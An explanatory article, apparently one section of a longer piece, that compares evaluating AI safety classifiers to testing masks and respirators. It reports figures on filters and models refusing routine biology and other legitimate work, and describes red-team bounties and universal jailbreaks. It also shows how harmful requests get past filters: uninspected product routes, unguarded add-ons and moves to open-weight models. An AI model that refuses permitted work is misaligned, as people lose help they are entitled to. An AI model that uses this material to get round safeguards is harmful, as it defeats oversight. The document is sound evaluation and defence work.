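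The KN95s did better on people than on the headform. One study had four volunteers and the other used a single head size, so it's hard to say which result is closer to what the public would get. But in both studies the KN95s let in several times as many particles as the N95, a difference that their sealed scores do not predict.

Tomkins and colleagues also tried to improve the medical masks. A brace, which presses the edges of a mask against the face, raised a Level 1 mask to between 85% and 90% and a Level 3 mask to 93% or 94%. Tying a cotton mask over the top helped nearly as much, raising the Level 1 mask from 52% to 84% and the Level 3 mask from 70% to 92%. Since a brace alone could do this, the second mask probably helped mostly by holding the first one down. Wearing one cotton ear-loop mask over another of the same kind, which adds a layer but little pressure at the edges, made no clear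 difference.

Adding a second mask over a respirator that already fits well may let more particles in. In *An upper bound on one-to-one exposure to infectious human respiratory particles*, seven people wore an FFP2 respirator whose material stopped nearly all particles. About 53% of the smallest particles got in when the nosepiece was left as it came out of the packet, and shaping it to the nose cut this to about 12%. Adding a surgical mask on top then raised the figure to about 21%, possibly because it bent the FFP2 out of shape or made it harder to breathe through. The researchers call this increase inconclusive because an extra mask had seemed to help in their earlier experiments.

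## Working out which harm an AI filter never sees

A particle counter inside a mask counts everything that gets in, so the tester doesn't need to know how each particle got there. AI filters have no equivalent, because the harmful answers go to many different people who have no reason to report them. An evaluator therefore has to decide which system the result will describe, and then find out which requests can reach the model without going through the classifier.

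Identifying an AI system takes more than the model's name. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's working group on biological evaluations treats each result as describing one specified system under one specified procedure (NTI 2026). The system includes the model's standing instructions, settings, tools and safeguards, and changing any of them can alter the score. Companies also sell the same model in several forms. GovAI therefore recommends that they report on safeguards for each major form, not once per model, because safeguards can differ between platforms and customer tiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise accepts that how well a safeguard works may depend on how the public gets access to the model.

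### Penetration, leakage and leaving

Once the evaluator has drawn the boundary, three different failures can explain why a harmful request succeeded:

| Failure | What happens | With a mask | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration | The classifier scores the exchange and lets it through | A particle passes through the material | A better classifier or a lower threshold |
| Leakage | The request takes a route in the same product that the classifier doesn't inspect | A particle enters at the edge | Inspecting that route |
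| Leaving | The user takes the request to another model | The wearer takes the mask off | Safeguards on the other model, if it can have any |

Most successful jailbreaks of a classifier are penetration rather than leakage, because the classifier scores the reworded request. The universal jailbreak from Anthropic's bounty programme was one example.

Confusing a leak with penetration leads a company to fix the wrong problem. If it mistakes penetration for a leak, it may extend its classifier to more products, and the same wording will get through on all of them. In the opposite case, it may spend months retraining a classifier that never received the request.

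When a case is hard to sort, a workable rule is to ask whether the classifier scored the text that contained the harm. An exchange that got past Anthropic's separate prompt and answer classifiers, before Cunningham and colleagues merged them, counts as penetration because both halves were scored, even though the fix was to give the classifier more context. If the harm is in an attachment that the classifier can't process, the failure is leakage.

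### Listing the routes and estimating coverage

The list of routes usually starts with the company's own apps and the programming interface it sells to developers. It should also include other companies' platforms that host the model, older versions still on sale, and schemes that give vetted researchers lighter safeguards. If images or files go to the model but not to the classifier, the list should include those kinds of input too. For each route, the evaluator records which classifier runs, at what threshold, and whether it scores the prompt, the answer or both. Design documents go out of date, so the evaluator should also send a marked test message down each route and check that a score comes back.

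*Coverage* is the share of relevant traffic that the filter inspects. It can be much lower for harmful attempts than for all conversations. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and its classifier inspects 9.8 million of them, or 98%. If 1 in 10,000 of the inspected conversations contains a harmful attempt, the classifier inspects 980 harmful attempts a day. If the rate is ten times higher on the uninspected routes, the remaining 200,000 conversations contain another 200. The classifier then inspects 980 of 1,180 harmful attempts, or 83%.

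The rate of harmful attempts is harder to measure on uninspected routes, because no classifier has scored that traffic. The company can take a random sample and run the classifier on it afterwards. In this example, a sample of 20,000 uninspected conversations would contain about 20 harmful attempts, and chance would often move that count by four or five. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would flag about 20 harmless ones too, so people have to read whatever it flags. On the inspected routes, where harm is rarer, false alarms would outnumber harmful attempts ten to one.

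The classifier will also miss some of the harm in the sample. If it misses the same proportion on every route, the errors cancel when the company calculates coverage. But the proportion may well differ between routes, for example if developers' requests look unlike the chats the classifier was trained on.

The company may be unable to read the traffic on some routes, perhaps because a customer's contract forbids storing it. Coverage of those routes is unknown, so the estimate should be a range. If the 200,000 uninspected conversations could contain from 20 to 2,000 harmful attempts, coverage is between 33% and 98%.

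### Why an average suits air but not a determined user

Suppose a company knows its routes, and each user makes one harmful attempt:

| Route | Share of harmful attempts | Share that succeed | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window, full classifier | 90% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Developer interface, lighter classifier | 8% | 20% | 1.6 points |
| Old add-on, no classifier | 2% | 100% | 2.0 points |

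Overall, 4.5% of attempts succeed. This figure comes from the same kind of weighted sum that gives the share of particles getting into a mask. Penetration accounts for 2.5 percentage points and leakage for 2, although the add-on carries very little traffic.

The 100% for the add-on pessimistically assumes that the model itself never refuses. Testing the model with the classifier switched off would measure how often it does. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, already does something close to this. It tests models that are as similar as possible to the ones users will get, and it also asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

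Suppose half of the users, from all three routes, find out about the add-on and move to it. All of them succeed, as do 4.5% of the rest, for a total of 52%. The company's classifiers are no worse than before, but coverage of harmful attempts has fallen from 98% to 49%. It therefore depends on what users do as well as on how the company built the product.

| Change to the safeguards | Nobody moves | Half move to the weakest route |
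|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 52.3% |
| Chat window's misses cut tenfold | 3.7% | 51.8% |
| Lighter classifier added to the add-on | 2.9% | 11.5% |
| Full classifier on every route | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Even a tenfold improvement in the main classifier, which would be a major achievement, lowers the total here by less than half a percentage point once people have moved. Putting a mediocre classifier on the neglected add-on lowers it far more. The add-on and the developer interface are then equally weak, so if only one were improved, users could switch to the other.

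An average is the right measure for air because the wearer breathes in a very large number of particles, so the average gives the dose, and a particle stopped by a fibre doesn't go on to enter through the gap beside the nose. A determined user can try one route after another and tell other people which ones worked. The success rate on the weakest route is a better estimate of the risk from that user, though even that may be too low. If the add-on had the lighter classifier, someone who tried each of the three routes once would succeed 37% of the time, assuming the chances were independent. Attackers who also adapt their wording would succeed more often.

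Most people who see a refusal are not determined attackers, so the true figure for a whole population lies somewhere between the two. If s is the share of users who move, A the average success rate and W the rate on the weakest route, then

share succeeding = (1 − s) × A + s × W

In the example, the tenfold improvement to the chat window saves 0.8 points if no users move to the add-on. If only 0.84% of users move, that gain is gone. An evaluator can therefore tell which repair should come first without a precise value of s.

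### Taking the mask off

Respirator researchers met the same arithmetic decades ago, because workers take their respirators off to talk, to eat or just for relief. Popendorf (1995), in *Error Analysis in Assessing Respirator Protection Factors*, worked out how much protection this costs. The *protection factor* is the same ratio as a fit factor, but measured at work. If W is now the protection factor while the respirator is on, and f is the fraction of time it is off, then over the whole shift

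effective protection factor = W / (1 + f × (W − 1))

A respirator with a protection factor of 100 lets in one-hundredth of the dust. If the wearer takes it off for 10 minutes in every 100, they breathe 10 minutes' worth of dust in that time and 0.9 minutes' worth in the other 90. The total is 10.9 minutes' worth, compared with 100 without a respirator, so the effective protection factor is about 9.

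A respirator with a factor of 1,000, ten times better, would raise this only to 9.9, and no respirator could raise it above 10. Better equipment also loses more of its protection from a short lapse. Popendorf calculates that a respirator with a factor of 10 can be off for nearly nine minutes in a four-hour shift before its effective factor falls by a quarter. With a factor of 1,000, taking the respirator off for five seconds causes the same drop.

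The formula assumes that the air is equally dusty whether the respirator is on or off. Popendorf reanalysed an earlier study of 187 respirators in coal mines, where miners wore them only about half the time and the average effective factor was 3.2. If the air were equally dusty throughout, wearing a respirator half the time could not give a factor above 2. The miners must have taken theirs off mainly where the air was cleaner, and the air must have been at least 2.2 times as dusty when they wore them as when they didn't.

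If the wearer in the first example takes the respirator off only where the air is five times cleaner, the effective factor rises from 9 to 32. If the air there is five times dirtier, it falls below 3. The dirtier case is probably the better comparison for AI, because a person with a harmful request has a reason to avoid the filter, whereas a miner has a reason to wear the respirator when the dust is thick.

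Industrial hygienists also have separate names for the different failures. AIHA, the American association for industrial hygiene, defines an "assigned protection factor" as the level of protection that a type of respirator should provide at least 95% of the time that people wear it properly. This factor accounts for penetration through the filter and leaks at the face seal and valves, but not for time with the respirator off. An AI company could similarly report one figure for penetration and leakage in its own product and a separate estimate for people who stop using it.

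### When the user goes to another model

The obvious option for someone avoiding a filter is an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that classifiers, monitoring and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training carries over to the published copy, but people with the weights can often undo it easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Some open-weight models rarely refuse in the first place. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

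How much a user gives up by leaving depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this in December 2026 by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

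Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on hacking, which matters more for misuse than a general score. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated attacks, it matched closed models released nearly seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of models from 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, reported that the successor model GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the average gap in general capability at four months.

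A general index can overstate or understate a particular harm. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls this unusual for a model launch and notes that nobody outside the company could check the announcement's numbers until the weights came out.

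Cost is unlikely to keep many people from leaving. AISI estimates that one long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did less well on the attack.

### Protection for a product and protection for society

These lags make a filter's value to society depend on what other models can do. Let b be the share of harmful attempts that a product's filters block, d the share of blocked users who go to another model, and k the share of their requests that the other model can fulfil. Then

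share of harm prevented = b × (1 − d × k)

With the three routes from the earlier example and no movement between them, b is 95.5%. Suppose half of the blocked users leave. If the best open-weight model can fulfil only a tenth of their requests, because these need the newest abilities, the filters prevent 91% of the harm. Some months later, when open-weight models can fulfil four-fifths of the same requests, the filters prevent 57%, but a test of the product would give the same score as before.

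So a filter on a leading closed model mostly delays people who are willing to switch to another model. AISI describes the lag similarly, as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The window currently lasts between three and seven months, depending on the measure.

People disagree about whether such a window is worth much. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight models had already closed the gap, which would leave little point in restricting a closed model such as Anthropic's Mythos. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. On that evidence, Uren's claim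 was premature, at least for the most difficult attacks. But the gap was a matter of months, and GLM-5.3 followed soon afterwards.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, raises a different objection, that capability in the wrong hands may do less damage than people expect. Lambert says GLM-5.3 did reach the level of Mythos, but more than a month after its release there was "little public evidence that much has changed". An exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a project in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each, but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a prepared website. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". If Lambert is right, the formula still gives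 the share of harmful requests that go unanswered, but many of the answered ones lead to no damage.

### Do refusals send people elsewhere?

The most uncertain number is d, the share of blocked users who leave. Raschka, AISI and Epoch AI compare models, so their results show what is available to someone who leaves but not how many people do. The 50% in the examples is only an illustration.

Experience with respirators gives some reason to expect that stricter filters increase the amount of harm that never reaches them. According to HSE's *Respiratory protective equipment at work* (2013), respirators can be uncomfortable and interfere with work, which can lead people to use them incorrectly. Wrong refusals also interfere with work, and switching to another chatbot is easier than finding another respirator.

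A company could measure part of the effect on its own users by setting slightly different filter thresholds for randomly chosen groups and comparing how many people in each group stop using the product after a borderline request. To learn where those people went, the company would also need a survey, or data from volunteers who let researchers record which AI services they use.

Even a good experiment of this kind would mostly measure how harmless users behave, because they make up nearly all of the traffic and a company can't responsibly relax its filter for harmful ones. People with harmful aims may behave differently. For example, someone who expects a refusal may go straight to an open-weight model, leaving no refusal in the company's records.

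## Testing a classifier on a fixed set of prompts

For AI filters, the closest equivalent to a sealed filtration test is to run the classifier on a fixed list of labelled prompts and count its mistakes. The result depends on the classifier's threshold and on which prompts are on the list.

### How to run the test

The evaluator starts by writing a policy that defines what counts as harmful. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, reports that people easily misjudge even well-labelled images when a minor clause in the policy changes the right answer. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, had to settle such details before testing a commercial filter that screens messages for fraud and bullying on platforms with young users. Under this policy, a victim's message describing a scam counts as harmful if the scam is still going on, because a moderator should step in, and harmless if it is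 over.

Next, the evaluator collects harmful and harmless examples. Some of the harmless ones should be hard to tell from the harmful ones because they share the same topic and vocabulary. Tuzhykov's 2,332 synthetic messages include legitimate bank warnings and copies of scam messages with the harmful part edited out. The filter wrongly flagged 5.8% of the edited copies but none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages, so a test whose only harmless examples were everyday messages would have missed these errors.

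People then label the examples, preferably without seeing each other's answers. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The two agreed on every post in the safe group but disagreed on 163 in the group that Bluesky had moderated. Labels in well-known test sets are also unreliable. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit that changed about 14% of the labels in BeaverTails and ToxicChat, with three people agreeing on each change. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of AI annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails samples. If 14% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score 86%, and a gap of two or three points between classifiers means little.

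The test prompts must stay out of the classifier's training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production filter whose developers set aside the training examples before drawing each test set from real traffic. Removing exact copies may not be enough, because new prompts in a familiar style can still be easier. Tuzhykov's filter caught 94% of the harmful messages written by Claude and 90% of those written by Google's Gemini, the two models that wrote nearly all of the set. It caught only 19 of the 28 written by a third model, Qwen. The sample is small, but it suggests the main result may be too high.

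The evaluator then chooses an acceptable wrong-refusal rate and sets the threshold to match, using harmless prompts that are not in the test set. With 1,000 such prompts and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Choosing the threshold on the test prompts would make the classifier look better than it is.

Finally, the evaluator runs the test at that threshold and reports the misses and wrong refusals separately, each with an interval for chance. Tuzhykov's filter flagged none of about 115 harmless English messages in the payment fraud category, but the 95% interval for its wrong-refusal rate still reaches 3.2%. With no errors among n harmless prompts, the top of the interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts) is

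upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

Showing that a classifier wrongly refuses fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts therefore requires testing it on more than 3,800 of them, even if it refuses none. Tuzhykov's whole collection has 1,153 prompts.

### Why one number is not enough

Many studies combine the two kinds of error into a single score. *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. The *F1 score* combines them:

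F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of harmful prompts and blocks 9% of harmless ones, as Llama Guard 3 did on the curated violations mentioned earlier. On a test set with 100 prompts of each kind, its F1 is 0.88. With 100 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, F1 falls to 0.16, although neither the classifier nor its threshold has changed.

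A *ROC curve* doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. It plots the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches against the share of harmless prompts it blocks, at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The area doesn't depend on the threshold either, which is a weakness, because a company has to run its classifier at a particular threshold. On Tuzhykov's English messages about gambling harm, every harmful message got a higher risk score than every harmless one, so the area was 1.000. The filter still recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied classifiers that read a language model's internal activity,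 with thresholds set to block 1% of harmless prompts. After an update to the language model, one classifier blocked 15% of them at its original threshold, while the area changed by less than 0.006.

Most of the area under the curve also comes from thresholds that nobody would use. A company that accepts wrong refusals on at most 0.1% of harmless prompts cares only about the first thousandth of the horizontal axis. *What Can Be Enforced?* compares three AI judges with nearly equal areas, about 0.81, whose curves differ visibly at low rates of wrong refusals. It recommends stating a target for each type of error, such as missing at most 5% of violations and blocking at most 10% of harmless actions.

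Composite scores can hide even more. The French AI safety organisation CeSIA publishes a "BELLS score" for AI filters. According to CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a quarter of the score comes from catching plainly harmful prompts, a quarter from catching adversarial ones and half from not flagging harmless ones. Borderline prompts don't count towards the score. If the half for harmless prompts is based on the share the filter allows, a filter that blocks nothing and a filter that blocks everything both score 50%.

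### The same classifier on different prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten publicly available guardrails on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B performed best on the public prompts, classifying 91% of them correctly, but it classified only 34% of the new ones correctly. Young reports that every model in the comparison did worse on the new prompts.

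The two parts differ in more than novelty, though. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guardrail that rarely blocks anything gets a better score on the public part. Young's totals are detailed enough to work out roughly how many of the harmful prompts alone each guardrail caught:

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
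|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 34% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87% | 42% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 85% | 47% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56% | 50% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | 25% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both parts. Its accuracy halved because the public part contained hundreds of harmless prompts that it rightly let through. The three guardrails at the top of the table did get much worse at catching harmful prompts, falling from more than four-fifths to at most half.

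They may have learned the public prompts, or very similar ones, during training. The new prompts may also be harder, and Young says the data can't show which explanation is right. Some of the labels are debatable too. One new prompt Young cites asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), and many reviewers would call that question harmless.

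In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Llama Guard 3's catch rate fell from 85% on the curated violations to 54% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, while its rate of wrong refusals was nearly unchanged at 10%. AgentDojo's harmful items were 35 instructions that an attacker wants to insert into material an agent reads. With so few items, the 95% interval for the 54% figure runs from about 38% to 70%, and the curated set had only 60 items in all. The drop may be because Llama Guard 3 screens for harmful content, while an instruction to send money may be harmful only because of who wrote it, which the text doesn't show.

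Changing the format can have a similar effect. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took a small guardrail trained on ordinary prompts and answers and trained it further on the same cases rewritten as conversations and agent logs. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, but hardly changed on the standard prompt and answer benchmarks. The standard benchmarks had not shown how badly the original guardrail handled the other formats.

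Biology is especially hard for general-purpose classifiers. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the biology software company LatchBio gave six open classifiers 33 tasks with a concealed biological hazard and 40 routine research tasks. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 76%, but it also refused 55% of the routine tasks. NVIDIA's Nemotron refused only 12% of the routine tasks but caught 9% of the hazards. Llama Guard 4 had the best overall accuracy, 58%, but a classifier that allowed everything would have scored 55%.

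LatchBio also tried every threshold for Shieldstral, a Mistral classifier that gives a continuous score. None worked well, because routine tasks tended to score as more dangerous than hazardous ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. At its strictest useful setting, Shieldstral caught 24% of the hazardous tasks and refused more than half of the routine ones.

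These tasks were much harder to catch than ordinary harmful requests because the hazard was in biological data that a text classifier may be unable to interpret. LatchBio pasted the data into the text that each classifier scored, so the misses still count as penetration, as do those in the other comparisons. In each case the evaluator changed what went into the filter, as a laboratory does when it tests a mask with smaller particles, and nothing bypassed the filter.

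### Wrong refusals and breathing resistance

Wrong refusals can put people off a strict classifier, just as breathing resistance can put them off a mask that filters well. The European mask standard sets a maximum breathing resistance as well as a minimum filtration. A test of classifiers could likewise set a maximum wrong-refusal rate before comparing how much harmful content they catch.

Wrong refusals mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles something dangerous, whereas a mask's breathing resistance affects every breath. A service could refuse one harmless request in a thousand overall and still refuse most of those a virologist makes.

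*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems refuse routine and hazardous biology tasks. The benchmark, from which LatchBio took its tasks, has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones with a concealed hazard. The researchers ran both sets three times on each of 16 combinations of AI model and agent software. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

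Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had processed the task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter refused 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself only 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filters reacted more to a request's wording than to its biology.

The researchers chose tasks that would expose this weakness. The routine tasks are full of alarming words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous ones avoid them, so the filters might do much better on plainly worded dangerous requests. Leakage may also explain some of the missed hazards, if a company's filter never scored the data file that contained the hazard. The researchers describe the routine tasks as a way to measure how strict a system is, not as "perfectly safe", and leave the right level of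 strictness to the developer.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a more closely matched test. It uses 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within each set, the task stays the same, but the protein comes from a harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous source. In May 2026, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

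The models that refused most were not always the best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It detected no more of the risky prompts than they did, so its additional refusals were of harmless prompts.

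A wrong refusal does more harm when an AI agent is partway through a long task, because one blocked step can stop the rest. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a strict filter checked each action before a small agent could carry it out. It cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it blocked 78% of proposed actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. On one group of office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the filter, the share completed fell from 26% to 16%.

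### When harm is rare, most flags are wrong

A wrong-refusal rate that looks tiny can still produce far more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95 of these and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the rest, which is about 5,000 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of the 5,095 flags are right, or about 2%. In general,

precision = (h × r) / (h × r + (1 − h) × w)

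where h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is the recall and w is the wrong-refusal rate. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%.

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would barely raise the 2%. For half of the flags to be right, the wrong-refusal rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. By the formula for intervals, it would take about 400,000 harmless prompts without an error to show that a classifier had reached that rate.

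Even with a precision of 2%, the classifier is useful as a first filter. Harmful exchanges make up 1 in 100,000 of the original traffic but about 1 in 54 of the flagged exchanges. A second, slower check would have to examine only about 5,000 exchanges instead of 10 million. If the company blocks everything the classifier flags, however, it turns away more than 50 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

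The true share of harmful exchanges is rarely known, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against AI-assisted fraud, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible shares. In one of its examples, a defence stops 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless interactions. If 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack, just under half of the interactions it stops are attacks.

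It also warns that deliberately difficult harmless prompts can make false alarms seem more common than they will be in ordinary traffic. An evaluator therefore needs both a set of hard harmless prompts, which is better for finding weaknesses and comparing classifiers, and a random sample of harmless prompts from real traffic, which is better for predicting how many users a classifier will wrongly refuse.

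### Why fixed tests are still worth running

Fixed tests are poor at predicting how much harm a classifier will stop in use, because scores change so much with the prompts and real users can change their prompts at will. But they have other uses, and they are quick to run. Tuzhykov ran all 2,332 messages through the filter three times in one day. The results were fairly repeatable, with only 3.2% of messages getting a different decision in at least one run. NIST, the US standards agency, accepts in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation, but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

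Testing with a fixed set of prompts costs little, so researchers can compare many filters. *BELLS-O* covers 28 filtering systems from 17 providers and measures their speed, price and both kinds of error. Hiring skilled people to attack all 28 would cost far more, and some of the differences in the results would come from differences between the attackers.

Fixed tests can also show which part of a system is responsible for a change. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* tested six guardrails in turn on the same simulated household robot agent, and used the same 300 safe tasks to count wrong refusals and completed tasks. Only the guardrail changed, so differences in the results could be attributed to it. LatchBio tested classifiers on their own because, when a commercial service refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether a classifier or some other safeguard was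 responsible.

The same approach works for tracking one filter over time, because an old test stays the same while the filter changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a filter whose developers keep retraining it to catch new attacks. They track its results on six public benchmarks, partly to see whether each round of training has made it worse at something it could already do.

A bad result on a fixed test is more informative than a good one. If a classifier misses harmful prompts that nobody has reworded to evade it, there is little reason to expect it to do better when people do reword them. If it catches nearly all of them, it may have learned to recognise only the prompts in the test. Wintermute and colleagues have therefore published only two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the full set, which also limits the spread of hazardous material. A developer can keep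 an old public set to compare results over the years and regularly write a new private one. If the classifier improves only on the public set, it has probably learned those prompts instead of getting better at recognising harm.

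## Testing the whole system against people who try to get past it

The closest AI counterpart of a fit test is red teaming on the complete product, with every safeguard running as it would for an ordinary user. The testers count every harmful answer they get, whether it came by penetration or leakage. The result depends on their skill, how long they try and what they count as a success.

### Choosing the attackers, the rules and the stopping point

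People taking a fit test follow prescribed exercises, so they all do much the same thing. Red-teamers have to be free to try whatever might work, so the tester controls only the conditions. Sharma and colleagues had to set these conditions for a bounty programme on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, which guarded a Claude model against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

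The 405 people invited, out of 800 applicants, ranged from professors and professional red-teamers to newcomers. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants received a description of the system. After their first submission, they learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more. A real attacker without scientific training would get no such help and might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out whether they worked.

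The reward affects what people look for. This bounty paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got the model to answer. In later programmes Anthropic raised the maximum to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions, because it mainly wanted to learn about universal jailbreaks.

The tester also has to define success. Participants in the first bounty had ten questions, and an AI grader compared each answer with a list of key details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as that model's answers usually did. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues show why it matters to require every answer with a simplified example of making a weapon, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are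 independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every one of ten steps is 0.6^10, or 0.6%.

An attacker who gets past the filter may still get poor answers, because the attack can make the assistant much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had beaten the first-generation classifiers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of the questions right, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other.

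Finally, the tester has to decide when to stop and whether the company may repair its safeguards during the test. Adjusting a respirator during a fit test voids the result, and changing a classifier halfway through a red-team test similarly makes the result hard to interpret. If the test ends without a success, the time spent is an essential part of the result. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate this time at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant.

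### Anthropic's first classifiers

None of the 113 reports in the bounty answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming fault that let some text reach the user after the classifier had flagged it. A fixed test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, because the classifier had worked. The bounty found it, much as a fit test finds a gap around a good filter.

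The system in the bounty was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A red-team result therefore needs a refusal rate measured at the same settings. Some tests that use fixed sets of attack prompts now measure refusals of harmless prompts too. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 expert-written attack prompts with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones, and a test of whether the refusals hold under common attacks.

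Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and ran an automated test of it with synthetic jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The 95% figure that Anthropic often gives for its first classifiers comes from this test, so it describes a different system from the one that held up in the bounty. No single jailbreak method in the automated test got answers to all ten questions, which suggested that the new version would resist universal jailbreaks too.

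In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a Claude model whose classifiers guarded against questions about chemical weapons. It left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days four participants did, and one of them had a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic later described as the product of a bounty programme. A second participant's method was borderline universal.

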